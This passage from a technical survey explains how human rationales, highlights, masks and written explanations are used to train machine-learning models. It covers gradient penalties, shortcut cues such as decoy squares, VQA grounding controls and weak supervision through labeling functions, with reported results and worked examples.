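|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

When a misleading sentence was added to the text, models trained on highlights lost 3 to 9 points more than models trained without them. Chen and colleagues conclude that highlights don't guarantee robustness, and warn that models may overfit to them. However, the models trained on highlights had scored higher on normal text, and with the misleading sentence added, the two groups scored nearly the same.

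In reading comprehension, the model trained on highlights selected the added sentence 59 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the other model. Human highlights show what relevant text looks like, but the training passages contained no sentences written to imitate it. Chen and colleagues partly fixed this by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and training the model not to select them. This cut the loss for the model trained on highlights from 8.8 to 3.9 points in fact checking.

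### Highlights in newer models

Several recent methods train a transformer's attention to concentrate on highlighted words, while others penalize its gradients on the remaining words. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four small transformers on 14 versions of six tasks. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations, about the number expected if highlights usually made no difference. The clearest exception was in recognizing arguments, where BERT's score rose by 14 percent on topics that were not in its training data but by only 1 percent on familiar ones. This supports the hope that explanations help under distribution shift, but ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, showed no such benefit.

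*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports that training BERT's attention on highlights raised its agreement with people from 0.13 to 0.54. Accuracy barely changed, from 69.0 percent for ordinary BERT to 69.6 percent. Sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness did not, so the closer match with people is weak evidence that the model relied more on the words they marked.

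These models are tiny by current standards, and they only classify text. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used highlights to improve the answers of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Annotators compared two answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked in each, and selected reasons from a list. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version was treated as preferred to the one before it. In the beef patties example, an annotator could highlight "I wonder if you're looking for", and the model could replace the guess with a suggestion.

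This reverses the 2007 method, which created a worse version of each text by removing the good evidence. It also adds little time for annotators, who took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds they needed just to choose one.

Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary comparisons. Its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, was 1634 compared with 1465, which corresponds to winning about 73 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 169-point gap ran from 4 to 247 points. The experiment also doesn't show how much the highlights contributed, since Llama might have improved its answers by rewriting them without highlights. A comparison with rewrites of randomly chosen passages would help measure that contribution. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method would improve frontier models.

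Developers may not need people to do the highlighting. In 2010, *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* reported that automatic highlights were as helpful as human ones. *Text2Grad* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark good and poor phrases in summaries. *Learning to Explain* (2026) used a language model to highlight movie-review sentences, after researchers refined its instructions using 30 human examples. They kept its highlights only when it also predicted the correct label, but a correct label doesn't guarantee that it marked the right words.

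Written reasons have had similarly mixed results. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), adding human reasons to the prompt raised one Claude model's score by 18 percent and lowered another's by 24 percent, while machine-written reasons helped more reliably. Still, although a language model can probably recognize praise in a movie review without help, it has less basis for guessing which passage a particular person disliked.

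### What to ask annotators to mark

Annotators can mark words or whole sentences. Carton and colleagues improved accuracy on reading comprehension by having their model select whole sentences, but doing so made no clear difference on fact checking. When collecting data, it is safer to have annotators mark words, because developers can later extend a marked word to its sentence but can't tell from a marked sentence which word was important.

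Whether highlights need to be complete depends on the training method. The contrast method doesn't assume unmarked text is irrelevant, so an overlooked passage only means one fewer hint. A model that learns to predict the highlights treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, so an overlooked passage gives it wrong training labels. Carton and colleagues found that removing words from highlights did much more damage than adding the same number of irrelevant ones. Annotators should therefore mark generously when a model will be trained to predict their highlights. Complete highlights also matter for testing, because otherwise a model loses points for finding evidence that the annotator skipped.

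Developers don't have to collect highlights for every example. With 1,600 movie reviews, highlighting passages in half the reviews gave 91.7 percent accuracy, compared with 92.2 percent from highlighting passages in all of them. Highlighting passages in just 200 reviews made a significant difference in training sets of up to 1,200.

Annotators rarely mark exactly the same words. One of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators averaged 5 passages per review and another 11, although most of their passages overlapped with at least one other person's. Eilertsen and colleagues kept a word if at least half the annotators had marked it. Kamp and colleagues tested two other ways of combining highlights on hate speech, and generally got better results when they kept every word that anyone had marked than when they kept only the words that everyone had marked. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators hardly ever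 agreed on exact passages, but the researchers kept all the highlights because each annotator had marked only some of the faults they might have accepted as reasonable.

Pooling highlights makes less sense when annotators disagree about a text's label, because each highlight supports only its own annotator's view. If one person calls a review positive and another negative, Zaidan and Eisner's model can still learn which words count as praise from the first person's highlights and which count as criticism from the second's.

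## Penalizing a model for relying on the wrong features

Besides highlighting what supports a label, people can mark what shouldn't affect it. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites classifiers that diagnosed pneumonia partly from hospital tags on chest X-rays. A doctor could mark the tag as irrelevant, and developers could then penalize the model for responding to it. Such penalties reliably make a model's explanations look better, but they do less to change which features the model uses. In the best-known test, random markings improved accuracy as much as human ones.

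### From a mask to a penalty

As with color in the stacking example, the slope of a model's output with respect to an irrelevant feature should be zero. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this idea into a training loss. For each example $n$, a person draws a mask, with $A_{nd}=1$ if feature $d$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The loss multiplies each slope by the mask, so that only marked features count, and squares the result, so that positive and negative slopes are equally bad:

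$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\theta$ holds the model's weights. The slope is a simple input attribution, a measure of how much each part of the input affects the output. Mitchell and Thrun's robot also learned from slopes, but it calculated the target slopes from a learned theory. In this loss the target is always zero, and a person decides which parts of the input it applies to.

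Ross and colleagues did not require large slopes on relevant features, because a model that is already sure of its answer should have small slopes even there, and nobody knows in advance how large the slopes should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, because people may mark features imprecisely.

Suppose a model has to predict whether a box is big enough for toys. Size $x_1$ is 1 for a large box and −1 for a small one. Redness $x_2$ is 2 for a red box and −2 for a blue one, because color stands out more to the camera. In training, every large box is red and every small box is blue. A logistic model and its slope with respect to redness are

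$$p=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2),\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=w_2(1-p)-w_2\,p=w_2(1-2p).$$

If a person marks redness as irrelevant, the loss for a large red box is

$$-\log p+\lambda_1 w_2^2(1-2p)^2+\lambda_2(w_1^2+w_2^2),$$

and by symmetry a small blue box has the same loss. The table gives the weights that minimize it when $\lambda_2$ is 0.01.

| | No penalty ($\lambda_1=0$) | Penalty ($\lambda_1=1$) |
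|---|---|---|
| Weight for size | 0.82 | 2.71 |
| Weight for redness | 1.64 | 0.07 |
| Chance that a large red box is big enough | 98.4% | 94.5% |
| Chance that a large blue box is big enough | 7.9% | 92.9% |

Without the penalty, the model relies mostly on redness, because a small weight on redness has a large effect on its predictions. This model fits the training data slightly better than the penalized one, but it rejects a large box when the color reverses.

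The loss uses logarithms because the slope of $p$ itself is $w_2\,p(1-p)$, which almost vanishes when the model is confident. Without them, a confident model could rely on redness with very little penalty.

### Decoy digits

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits. They added a small gray square to a corner of each image. Its shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. A small neural network that scored 96 percent on the original test digits scored 55 percent on the altered ones, despite 99.6 percent accuracy in training. When the researchers masked the squares and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to its original level.

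Developers usually set the strength of a penalty by checking accuracy on held-out data, but a model that relies on the gray squares would also score well on held-out images that contain them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction error and the penalty are about the same size. If the penalty is far larger, the model fails to learn from the labels and does no better than chance.

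People don't have to mask every example. In a simpler task, where two rules fitted the data, masks on 50 examples (0.2 percent of the data) were enough to switch a network from one rule to the other, although every training batch had to include some masked examples.

The same penalty can help when nobody knows which features to mask. Ross and colleagues trained a network, masked the features with the steepest slopes, and trained another network with a penalty for relying on them. An expert can then compare the networks and pick the one that relies on the most sensible features. On the decoy digits, one repetition was enough to recover the original accuracy.

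### Correcting the model as it trains

People who draw masks in advance have to guess which cues a model will pick up. Explanatory interactive learning lets them respond to the model's own explanations. Teso and Kersting introduced the approach in 2019 with a method called CAIPI, and Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, extended it. Each round has four steps:

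1. The system selects an informative example and predicts its label.
2. It shows a person the prediction and the parts of the input that most affected it.
3. The person corrects a wrong label. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that shouldn't have mattered.
4. The system trains on the correction and selects another example.

A correction can serve as a mask for the gradient penalty. CAIPI instead copies the example, randomizes the marked parts, and keeps the label. This also works for models without gradients.

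On pictures of clothing with decoy squares, test accuracy was 48 percent without corrections. It rose to 82 percent with one altered copy of each image and 85 percent with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85 percent. A program supplied perfect corrections, so accuracy might be lower with real annotators.

Schramowski and colleagues also trained a network to detect a disease in sugar beet leaves from hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. Its accuracy was suspiciously high, at 99 percent, and the explanations showed that it recognized diseased samples by the nutrient gel around the leaf. A biologist decided that the background was always irrelevant, and training with the penalty reduced accuracy to 95 percent on the same kind of images.

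To test whether the network now relied on the leaf, the researchers replaced the background in the test images. When they filled it with the average color of whole images, accuracy was 50 percent without the penalty and 82 percent with it. When they filled it with the average background color, accuracy was 81 percent without the penalty and 87 percent with it, so the penalty's apparent benefit depends heavily on how researchers replace the background. With ordinary color photographs, no setting they tried made the network ignore the background completely.

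### Matching human attention

Other methods also train a model to rely on the right features. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) does this for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often answer from the question alone, for example by calling bananas yellow however ripe they look.

Earlier researchers had given people blurred pictures and let them sharpen the parts they needed to answer each question. The resulting attention maps covered about 6 percent of the training data. HINT divides a picture into regions and ranks them by human attention. It then calculates each region's importance to the model, $\alpha_r$, by adding up the slopes of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. The loss is

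$$\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\left|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\right|+\lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains every pair in which people found $r$ more important but the model relied more on $r'$, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction error. Using ranks avoids having to decide how large the slopes should be.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset whose most common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport" questions might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5 to 46.7 percent.

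Training the model's attention weights to match the human maps had no such effect, leaving accuracy at 39.4 percent. Even with the right attention weights, the network's later layers can ignore the picture. The researchers checked this by hiding regions of the picture and measuring how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the slopes but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

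### Random regions worked as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the test with deliberately bad guidance in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They studied HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), a similar method by Jialin Wu and Raymond Mooney that can find the important regions from people's written explanations. In one version, the researchers inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In two others, they assigned importance at random, either once or again on each pass through the data. A comparison using explanations that are random or belong to the wrong examples is called a shuffled-rationale control.

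The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is for models trained and tested on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same.

| Guidance | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test | HINT, VQA-CP training | HINT, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
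| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 59.4 |

Inverted guidance produced about 98 percent of HINT's gain on VQA-CP. The differences between good and bad guidance on that test were not statistically significant, and HINT models given human guidance and those given bad guidance were both right or both wrong on about 90 percent of questions.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gain came from regularization, meaning that the extra loss kept the models from fitting the training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data and less common in the test data. A model can therefore improve by answering "no" less often, without making better use of the picture. HINT's accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41.1 to 65.2 percent with human guidance, and to 67.2 percent with inverted guidance. With human guidance, its accuracy rose by less than 2 points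 on questions about numbers and by 0.3 points on the remaining questions.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the guidance with a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, toward zero. When they applied this penalty to a fixed 1 percent of the training data, the model reached 48.9 percent accuracy.

Human guidance had some effect on what the models relied on. For 30 percent of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones, a higher share than with bad guidance. However, this improvement did not lead to better accuracy.

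The experiment covered only two methods, on a test where forgetting improves the score, so better methods might still benefit from human guidance. But it means that outperforming an unguided model isn't enough to show that the guidance caused the improvement. Shrestha and colleagues recommend also reporting training accuracy, because a model that has learned to use the right regions shouldn't become much worse on its training data.

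### Meeting the penalty while using the cue

Because a slope holds only near one example, a model can also satisfy the gradient penalty and still use the cue. Suppose a more flexible model scores a box as $x_1+h(x_2)$, where

$$h(x_2)=\frac{12x_2-x_2^3}{8},\qquad h'(x_2)=\frac{12-3x_2^2}{8}.$$

The slope is zero at redness values of 2 and −2, the only ones in the training data, so the model incurs no penalty. But $h(2)=2$ and $h(-2)=-2$, so the model gives a large red box a 95 percent chance of being big enough and a large blue box a 27 percent chance.

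Heo and colleagues found similar behavior in a small neural network. They also showed mathematically, for a simpler kind of model, that zero slopes at the training examples make a model ignore a feature everywhere only if the model is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can also weaken its response to relevant features.

Their alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the model to keep giving the right answer. In the strongest versions, an algorithm looks for the most damaging change or calculates a limit on how much damage any change could do. For the large red box, this would effectively add a large blue box with the same label to the training data.

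They tested this on digits beside a decoy that filled half of each image, and on skin images where a colored patch appeared only in noncancerous cases. The skin-image results are for whichever group the model classified worst.

| Training method | Decoy digits, accuracy | Skin images, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Most damaging changes | 67.6% | 64.4% |
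| Both | 96.9% | 67.5% |

Combining the methods helped most with the digits, where the irrelevant area was so large that searching for damaging changes didn't work well by itself.

Attribution can also mislead people about which model will generalize best. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on medical images using experts' masks. Several ways of using the masks improved accuracy under distribution shift, but networks whose attribution matched the masks more closely were not reliably more accurate. In an artificial task, a network trained on images with a misleading cue scrambled generalized well even though its attribution maps still highlighted the cue.

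In a study of 106 people by Schramowski and colleagues, correct explanations could increase trust in a model that still made many mistakes. A penalty that improves only a model's explanations could have the same effect.

### Replies to the random-region result

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that human guidance could pass the test that HINT had failed. Its method trains a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it has only the unimportant ones, to give the unimportant regions no weight, and to rank regions roughly as people do. On questions about computer-generated scenes, where the common answers in testing differed from those in training, this raised accuracy from 36.8 to 43.8 percent, while random guidance lowered it to 33.3 percent.

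Ying and colleagues also trained a model on randomly chosen regions, with no human guidance, and it reached 39.1 percent. The fairest estimate of the gain from human guidance is therefore 4.7 points instead of 7. On two photo datasets, the corresponding gains were about 2 and 3 points. Most earlier methods did not clearly beat the unguided models.

They also found that when explanations faithfully reflected what the model used, those that best matched human judgments accompanied correct answers about 90 percent of the time, and those that matched worst only about 12.5 percent. Among unfaithful explanations, the match had almost no relationship with accuracy. Developers should therefore check faithfulness before treating a match with a person's mask as evidence of good reasoning.

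*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) raised a different objection, that the relevant objects were often missing from the model's input. These models work from a list of objects that another program detects in the picture. In one large dataset, the list contained everything needed for only 30 percent of training questions. Guidance based on location also marked an average of 5.4 objects as relevant when only 2.6 were.

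Reich and Schultz added the missing objects during training and tested the models on questions for which the input was complete. When the common answers changed between training and testing, HINT went from 1.1 points worse than an unguided model to 1.6 points better, and Ying and colleagues' method went from 1.7 to 6.3 points better. Their method gained only 3.9 points when the guidance still included irrelevant nearby objects, so the accuracy of the guidance mattered too. A developer whose guidance seems useless should first check that the model receives the marked evidence.

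### Recent results and larger models

The most direct comparison of the techniques is *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), which tested separately the four requirements that Ying and colleagues had combined. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues to the training images: a colored square, a matching type of background, or a color cast over the whole picture.

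Penalizing attribution outside the clothing, or aligning it with the clothing, increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but improved accuracy after the cue became random by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested each model on the clothing alone and on the cue alone, which shows more directly than any attribution map what the model can use. Training on the clothing alone shifted models away from the colored squares and the strongest background cues, but worked less well for the color cast, which a mask can't separate from the clothing.

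Vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, can now do some of the work of marking irrelevant features. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that these models are quickly removing the need for hand-drawn masks. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), a vision-language model examines a smaller model's attribution maps and flags possible spurious cues. This saves people work, but the masks reflect what the vision-language model classifies as irrelevant.

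Researchers have also tried to make vision-language models themselves rely on the right evidence. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) pursues HINT's goal without human attention maps. It trains LLaVA-1.5, a small model by current standards, only on the parts of answers for which the picture is most informative. After training, the model relied less on misleading text accompanying a picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) includes a prompt that asks models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them. The prompt is easy to use, but it doesn't guarantee that models will ignore those features.

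*GridVQA-X* (2026) uses this kind of supervision to build test cases for explanation methods. It trains one model to follow the relevant evidence and another to exploit planted shortcuts, so researchers know what each explanation should show.

For now, the evidence favors using people's masks to change the training inputs, and adding a gradient penalty when the irrelevant area is large. Most of that evidence comes from small image models. The methods would be harder to apply to chatbot answers, because length and tone are properties of the whole answer and an annotator can't draw a mask around them.

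## Turning written explanations into labeling rules

Annotators can explain in words reasons that they can't express with a mask, and developers can turn those explanations into rules that label new examples. If an annotator labels an email "spam, because it asks for a password", a program can search 50,000 other emails for password requests and label the matches as spam. If it finds 1,200 matches, it has produced 1,200 labels from one explanation.

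Some of those labels will be wrong, so developers combine the labels from many rules. Training on labels from many noisy sources is called weak supervision. In early experiments it saved a lot of labeling, as long as people's reasons included something a program could look for. Language models can now write many of these rules, but reasons like "it's clearer" are still hard to turn into rules.

### Learning to read the explanation

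A semantic parser converts a sentence into an expression that a computer can run. Training one normally requires many sentences that experts have already translated by hand. Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2017), in *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations*, avoided this by learning the parser and the concept together. (Mitchell also co-wrote the 1986 paper on explanation-based generalization.)

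Their method relies on correct readings being more useful for classification than incorrect ones. Suppose a professor explains that emails from people seeking a postdoc "usually" include a CV. A parser might wrongly look for attachments containing the word "usually", but that rule wouldn't separate these emails from others. The program therefore alternates between two steps. It first estimates which emails each statement applies to, favoring readings that help it classify the labeled emails. It then updates the parser and the classifier to fit those estimates.

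Online workers wrote 1,030 emails and 235 statements about seven kinds of email, such as meeting requests and reminders. Classifiers were scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged emails that are of the right kind with the share of emails of that kind that are flagged. With 10 labeled examples, the classifier that used the statements averaged 59.8 out of 100, compared with 48.7 for the best classifier that used only the text of the emails. The parser recovered the exact meaning of just 30 percent of the statements, but replacing its interpretations with correct ones raised the score only to 64.1.

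In this method, each statement becomes a yes-or-no feature of an email, so the classifier still learns only from labeled emails.

### From features to labels

Hancock and colleagues used explanations to label new examples instead. Their system, Babble Labble, works in five steps:

1. An annotator labels an example and explains why. In one task, the annotator decides whether a sentence implies that two people are married, and might answer yes because "her husband" appears within three words of the second name.
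2. A parser with about 200 handwritten rule templates generates the labeling functions that the explanation could mean. It can skip words it doesn't recognize.
3. Filters discard any function that fails to give the annotator's label on the original example, gives every example the same label, or largely repeats another function. If several functions from one explanation remain, the system keeps the one that applies to the fewest examples.
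4. A label model estimates each function's accuracy and combines the votes on each unlabeled example into a probability.
5. A classifier trains on these probabilities.

The third step resolves many ambiguities. For example, the "right" in "right before" could mean "immediately" or "to the right". If "his wife" is to the left of the name in the original sentence, the second reading gives the wrong result and the filter removes it.

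The fifth step lets the system learn signs that nobody mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, the phrase "could produce a" became one of the classifier's strongest signs of a causal link, although no explanation contained any of those words. Across three tasks, the classifier scored 4.3 points higher on average than the label model alone.

### Weighing the votes

The simplest label model comes from Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*. It assumes that once the true label is fixed, one function's errors say nothing about another's. It also assumes that each function is equally accurate on both classes, and that whether a function abstains doesn't depend on the true label. The odds that a message is spam are then

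$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{not spam}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{not spam})}\prod_i\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\right)^{\lambda_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the accuracy of function $i$, and its vote $\lambda_i$ is 1 for spam, −1 for not spam and 0 for an abstention. Suppose three functions vote on one message, and half of all messages are spam.

| Function | Accuracy | Vote | Effect on the odds of spam |
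|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password | 0.9 | Spam | × 9 |
| Greets the recipient by name | 0.7 | Not spam | × 3/7 |
| Contains no links | 0.6 | Not spam | × 2/3 |

The odds are 9 × 3/7 × 2/3 ≈ 2.57, so the message has a 72 percent chance of being spam, even though most of the votes were against spam. The probability also depends on how common spam is. If only 10 percent of messages are spam, the same votes give 22 percent.

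The accuracies can be estimated without labeled messages, because they determine how often the functions agree. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, the first two functions are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of the messages they both vote on. The first and third agree on 58 percent, and the second and third on 54 percent. If every function does better than chance, only one set of accuracies produces these three rates. In practice, Ratner and colleagues choose the accuracies that make all the observed votes most probable.

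Weighting the votes doesn't always help much. In tests of *Snorkel*, the software that Babble Labble uses for this step, weighting improved label accuracy over a simple majority vote by between 0.1 and 7 percentage points on five datasets (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017). It helps little when each example receives very few votes, because they rarely conflict, or a great many, because the majority is usually right anyway.

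### What 30 explanations were worth

Hancock and colleagues tested Babble Labble on three tasks with 5,546 to 22,195 unlabeled examples each. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in news articles | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
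| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Enzymes called kinases that act on proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

The researchers' claim of a 5- to 100-fold saving compares the number of explanations with the number of labels. Each explanation took twice as long as a label, so the saving in time was about half as large. The saving also had a limit. On the protein task, 1,000 labels gave a score of 57.6, well above the explanations' score.

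The experiment favored explanations in some ways. Annotators saw examples of every kind of expression the parser could handle. For the disease task, the explanations were English translations of existing computer code, so they don't show what annotators would write unprompted. The researchers also chose the settings for both methods using 773 to 2,796 labeled examples, which a developer with time for only 60 labels wouldn't have.

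Imperfect parsing did surprisingly little harm. In the married-couples task, the parser generated 156 functions from 30 explanations, and only 10 percent were correct. The filters left 19, of which 84 percent were correct. Removing the filters lowered the average score across the three tasks from 46.6 to 31.2. Keeping them and replacing the parser's output with perfect translations raised the average only from 46.6 to 46.8.

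A misreading of an explanation can be as useful as the correct reading. One annotator explained that two people were married because "husband" came right before the first name. A labeling function that followed this explanation correctly was 13.6 percent accurate, while one that looked for "husband" right before the second name was 66.2 percent accurate. When the researchers changed one element at a time in correct functions, they found a more accurate version 57 percent of the time. They used the test data for this search, so some of the improvements may be luck. Still, the results suggest that people's explanations are better as starting points than as finished rules.

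### Matching similar words

Many explanations produce rules too specific to label more than a few examples. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, describe a restaurant review labeled positive because "fair" comes directly before "price". A rule that required this exact wording would miss "a fair enough price" and "reasonable price". They found that people add detailed conditions to describe the example fully, so the resulting rules are accurate but rarely apply.

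Their system, NExT, replaces yes-or-no checks with scores between 0 and 1. A neural network scores how similar a phrase is to the one in the explanation, and a condition about distance gets a partial score if it nearly holds. When a rule requires two conditions with scores $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined score is $\max(p_1+p_2-1,\,0)$. If "reasonable" scores 0.8 for similarity to "fair" and its position scores 1, the rule matches with a score of 0.8. Scores of 0.7 and 0.6 would combine to 0.3. Each unlabeled sentence gets the label of its best-matching rule, and sentences with higher match scores count more in training.

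The table compares F1 scores on two tasks about relationships between people, places or things, and two about customer reviews.

| Method | TACRED (relationships) | SemEval (relationships) | Restaurant reviews | Laptop reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules alone | 23.3 | 33.9 | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Classifier trained on strict rules' combined votes | 30.8 | 43.9 | 71.2 | 61.5 |
| Classifier trained on labels that took the same time to collect | 30.4 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 52.0 |
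| NExT | 45.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |

The gains were clearest for relationships. On the reviews, a method that combined the equal-time labels with unlabeled sentences scored 74.1 and 61.7, close to NExT's scores. Wang and colleagues found that removing the similarity scores lowered NExT's results by 4 to 9 points, which supports their view that strict matching was the main limitation.

### Explanations as features

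Murty, Koh and Liang (2020), in *ExpBERT*, replaced the parser with BERT, which had already been trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They wrote general statements such as "the two people went on a honeymoon" and used BERT to compare each statement with each text. Each comparison produced 768 numbers, which a small classifier used as features. BERT could respond to meanings that the earlier grammars couldn't express.

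Adding 40 statements, each written in about a minute or less, raised the F1 score for identifying married couples from 52.9 to 63.5. Babble Labble's parser raised it only to 53.6 with the same statements. With the statements, about 2,000 labeled examples were as useful as 22,000 without them. In a shuffled-rationale control, replacing the words in the statements with random ones reduced the score to 56.4, so the improvement depended at least partly on the statements' content.

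However, Murty and colleagues kept BERT fixed and trained only the classifier on top of it. In *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, Cui and Chen (2023) repeated the experiment but trained BERT too. They also replaced the explanations with a few artificial words that started with no meaning and changed during training.

| Added text | Married couples, BERT fixed | Married couples, BERT trained | Diseases, BERT fixed | Diseases, BERT trained |
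|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 75.5 | 49.7 | 57.8 |
| Written explanations | 63.5 | 76.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| Artificial words | 64.7 | 76.7 | 53.5 | 57.3 |

Training BERT on the labels improved the results far more than explanations had, and once it was trained, explanations added almost nothing. They also didn't reduce the number of labels needed, and they made training at least 20 times slower. Cui and Chen conclude that the extra text mainly gives the model more room to adapt. This is strong evidence against using explanations as features when labels are plentiful. It applies less to Babble Labble, which uses explanations to produce labels that developers don't have.

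### Rules written by language models

Language models solved much of the parsing problem. In 2021, *Teach me how to Label* used one to translate explanations into labeling functions. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) used prompts as labeling functions. A developer can ask a model "Does this message ask for a password?" and count the answer as a vote, without anticipating phrases such as "confirm your login details". *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) gives a model one written rule at a time, and the model either applies the rule's label to the text or abstains.

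This requires a model call for every combination of rule and text, so 30 rules and 50,000 messages need 1.5 million calls. The model may also answer based on whether the message seems like spam overall instead of checking the stated reason. Code takes less compute to run, gives the same result every time, and is easier to inspect.

A language model can write that code. *The ALCHEmist* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reported that having models write labeling programs cost about 500 times less than having them label every example, and that the results were 12.9 percent better on average. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a model wrote programs that label documents by their relevance to a search. On three years of a standard search test, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Writing them cost less than 50 cents per search topic, no matter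 how many documents they labeled.

Programs can judge chatbot answers too. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) found that model-written programs gave 15.8 percent more consistent judgments than Qwen2.5-14B, a small model by current standards. On difficult conversations from RewardBench, a test for reward models, a model trained on the programs' judgments also did better than one trained on a language model's judgments.

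The rules still need checking. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* that model-written rules often look only for particular words and repeat each other. Their system adds rules based on word statistics and meaning, then removes unreliable or redundant ones. On 11 datasets, its rules labeled an average of 98.9 percent of examples, compared with 78.6 to 95.1 percent for earlier systems, and classifiers trained on the labels scored 3 to 46 percent higher.

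People can also review the rules directly. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), three researchers checked 50 rules that a model had written to tell similar categories apart, and accepted 87.3 percent on average. They were judging their own system, and they recommend expert approval for high-stakes uses. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), people comment on a model's rules and the model then revises them.

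In most of these systems, the model works out the rules from a task description or labeled examples, without an annotator's reasons, so the results don't show how much those reasons would add.

### Broad rules and repeated votes

A reason can be true of one example and still make a poor rule. Suppose 500 of 10,000 emails are spam, and a rule that labels any email containing "password" as spam catches 300 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 9,500 (2 percent), including warnings never to share a password, so only 61 percent of its 490 spam labels are correct. Babble Labble's filter wouldn't catch this, because it only checks that the rule works on the email the annotator was explaining. Annotators seldom state a rule's limits, which an explanation-based learning program could derive from its domain theory.

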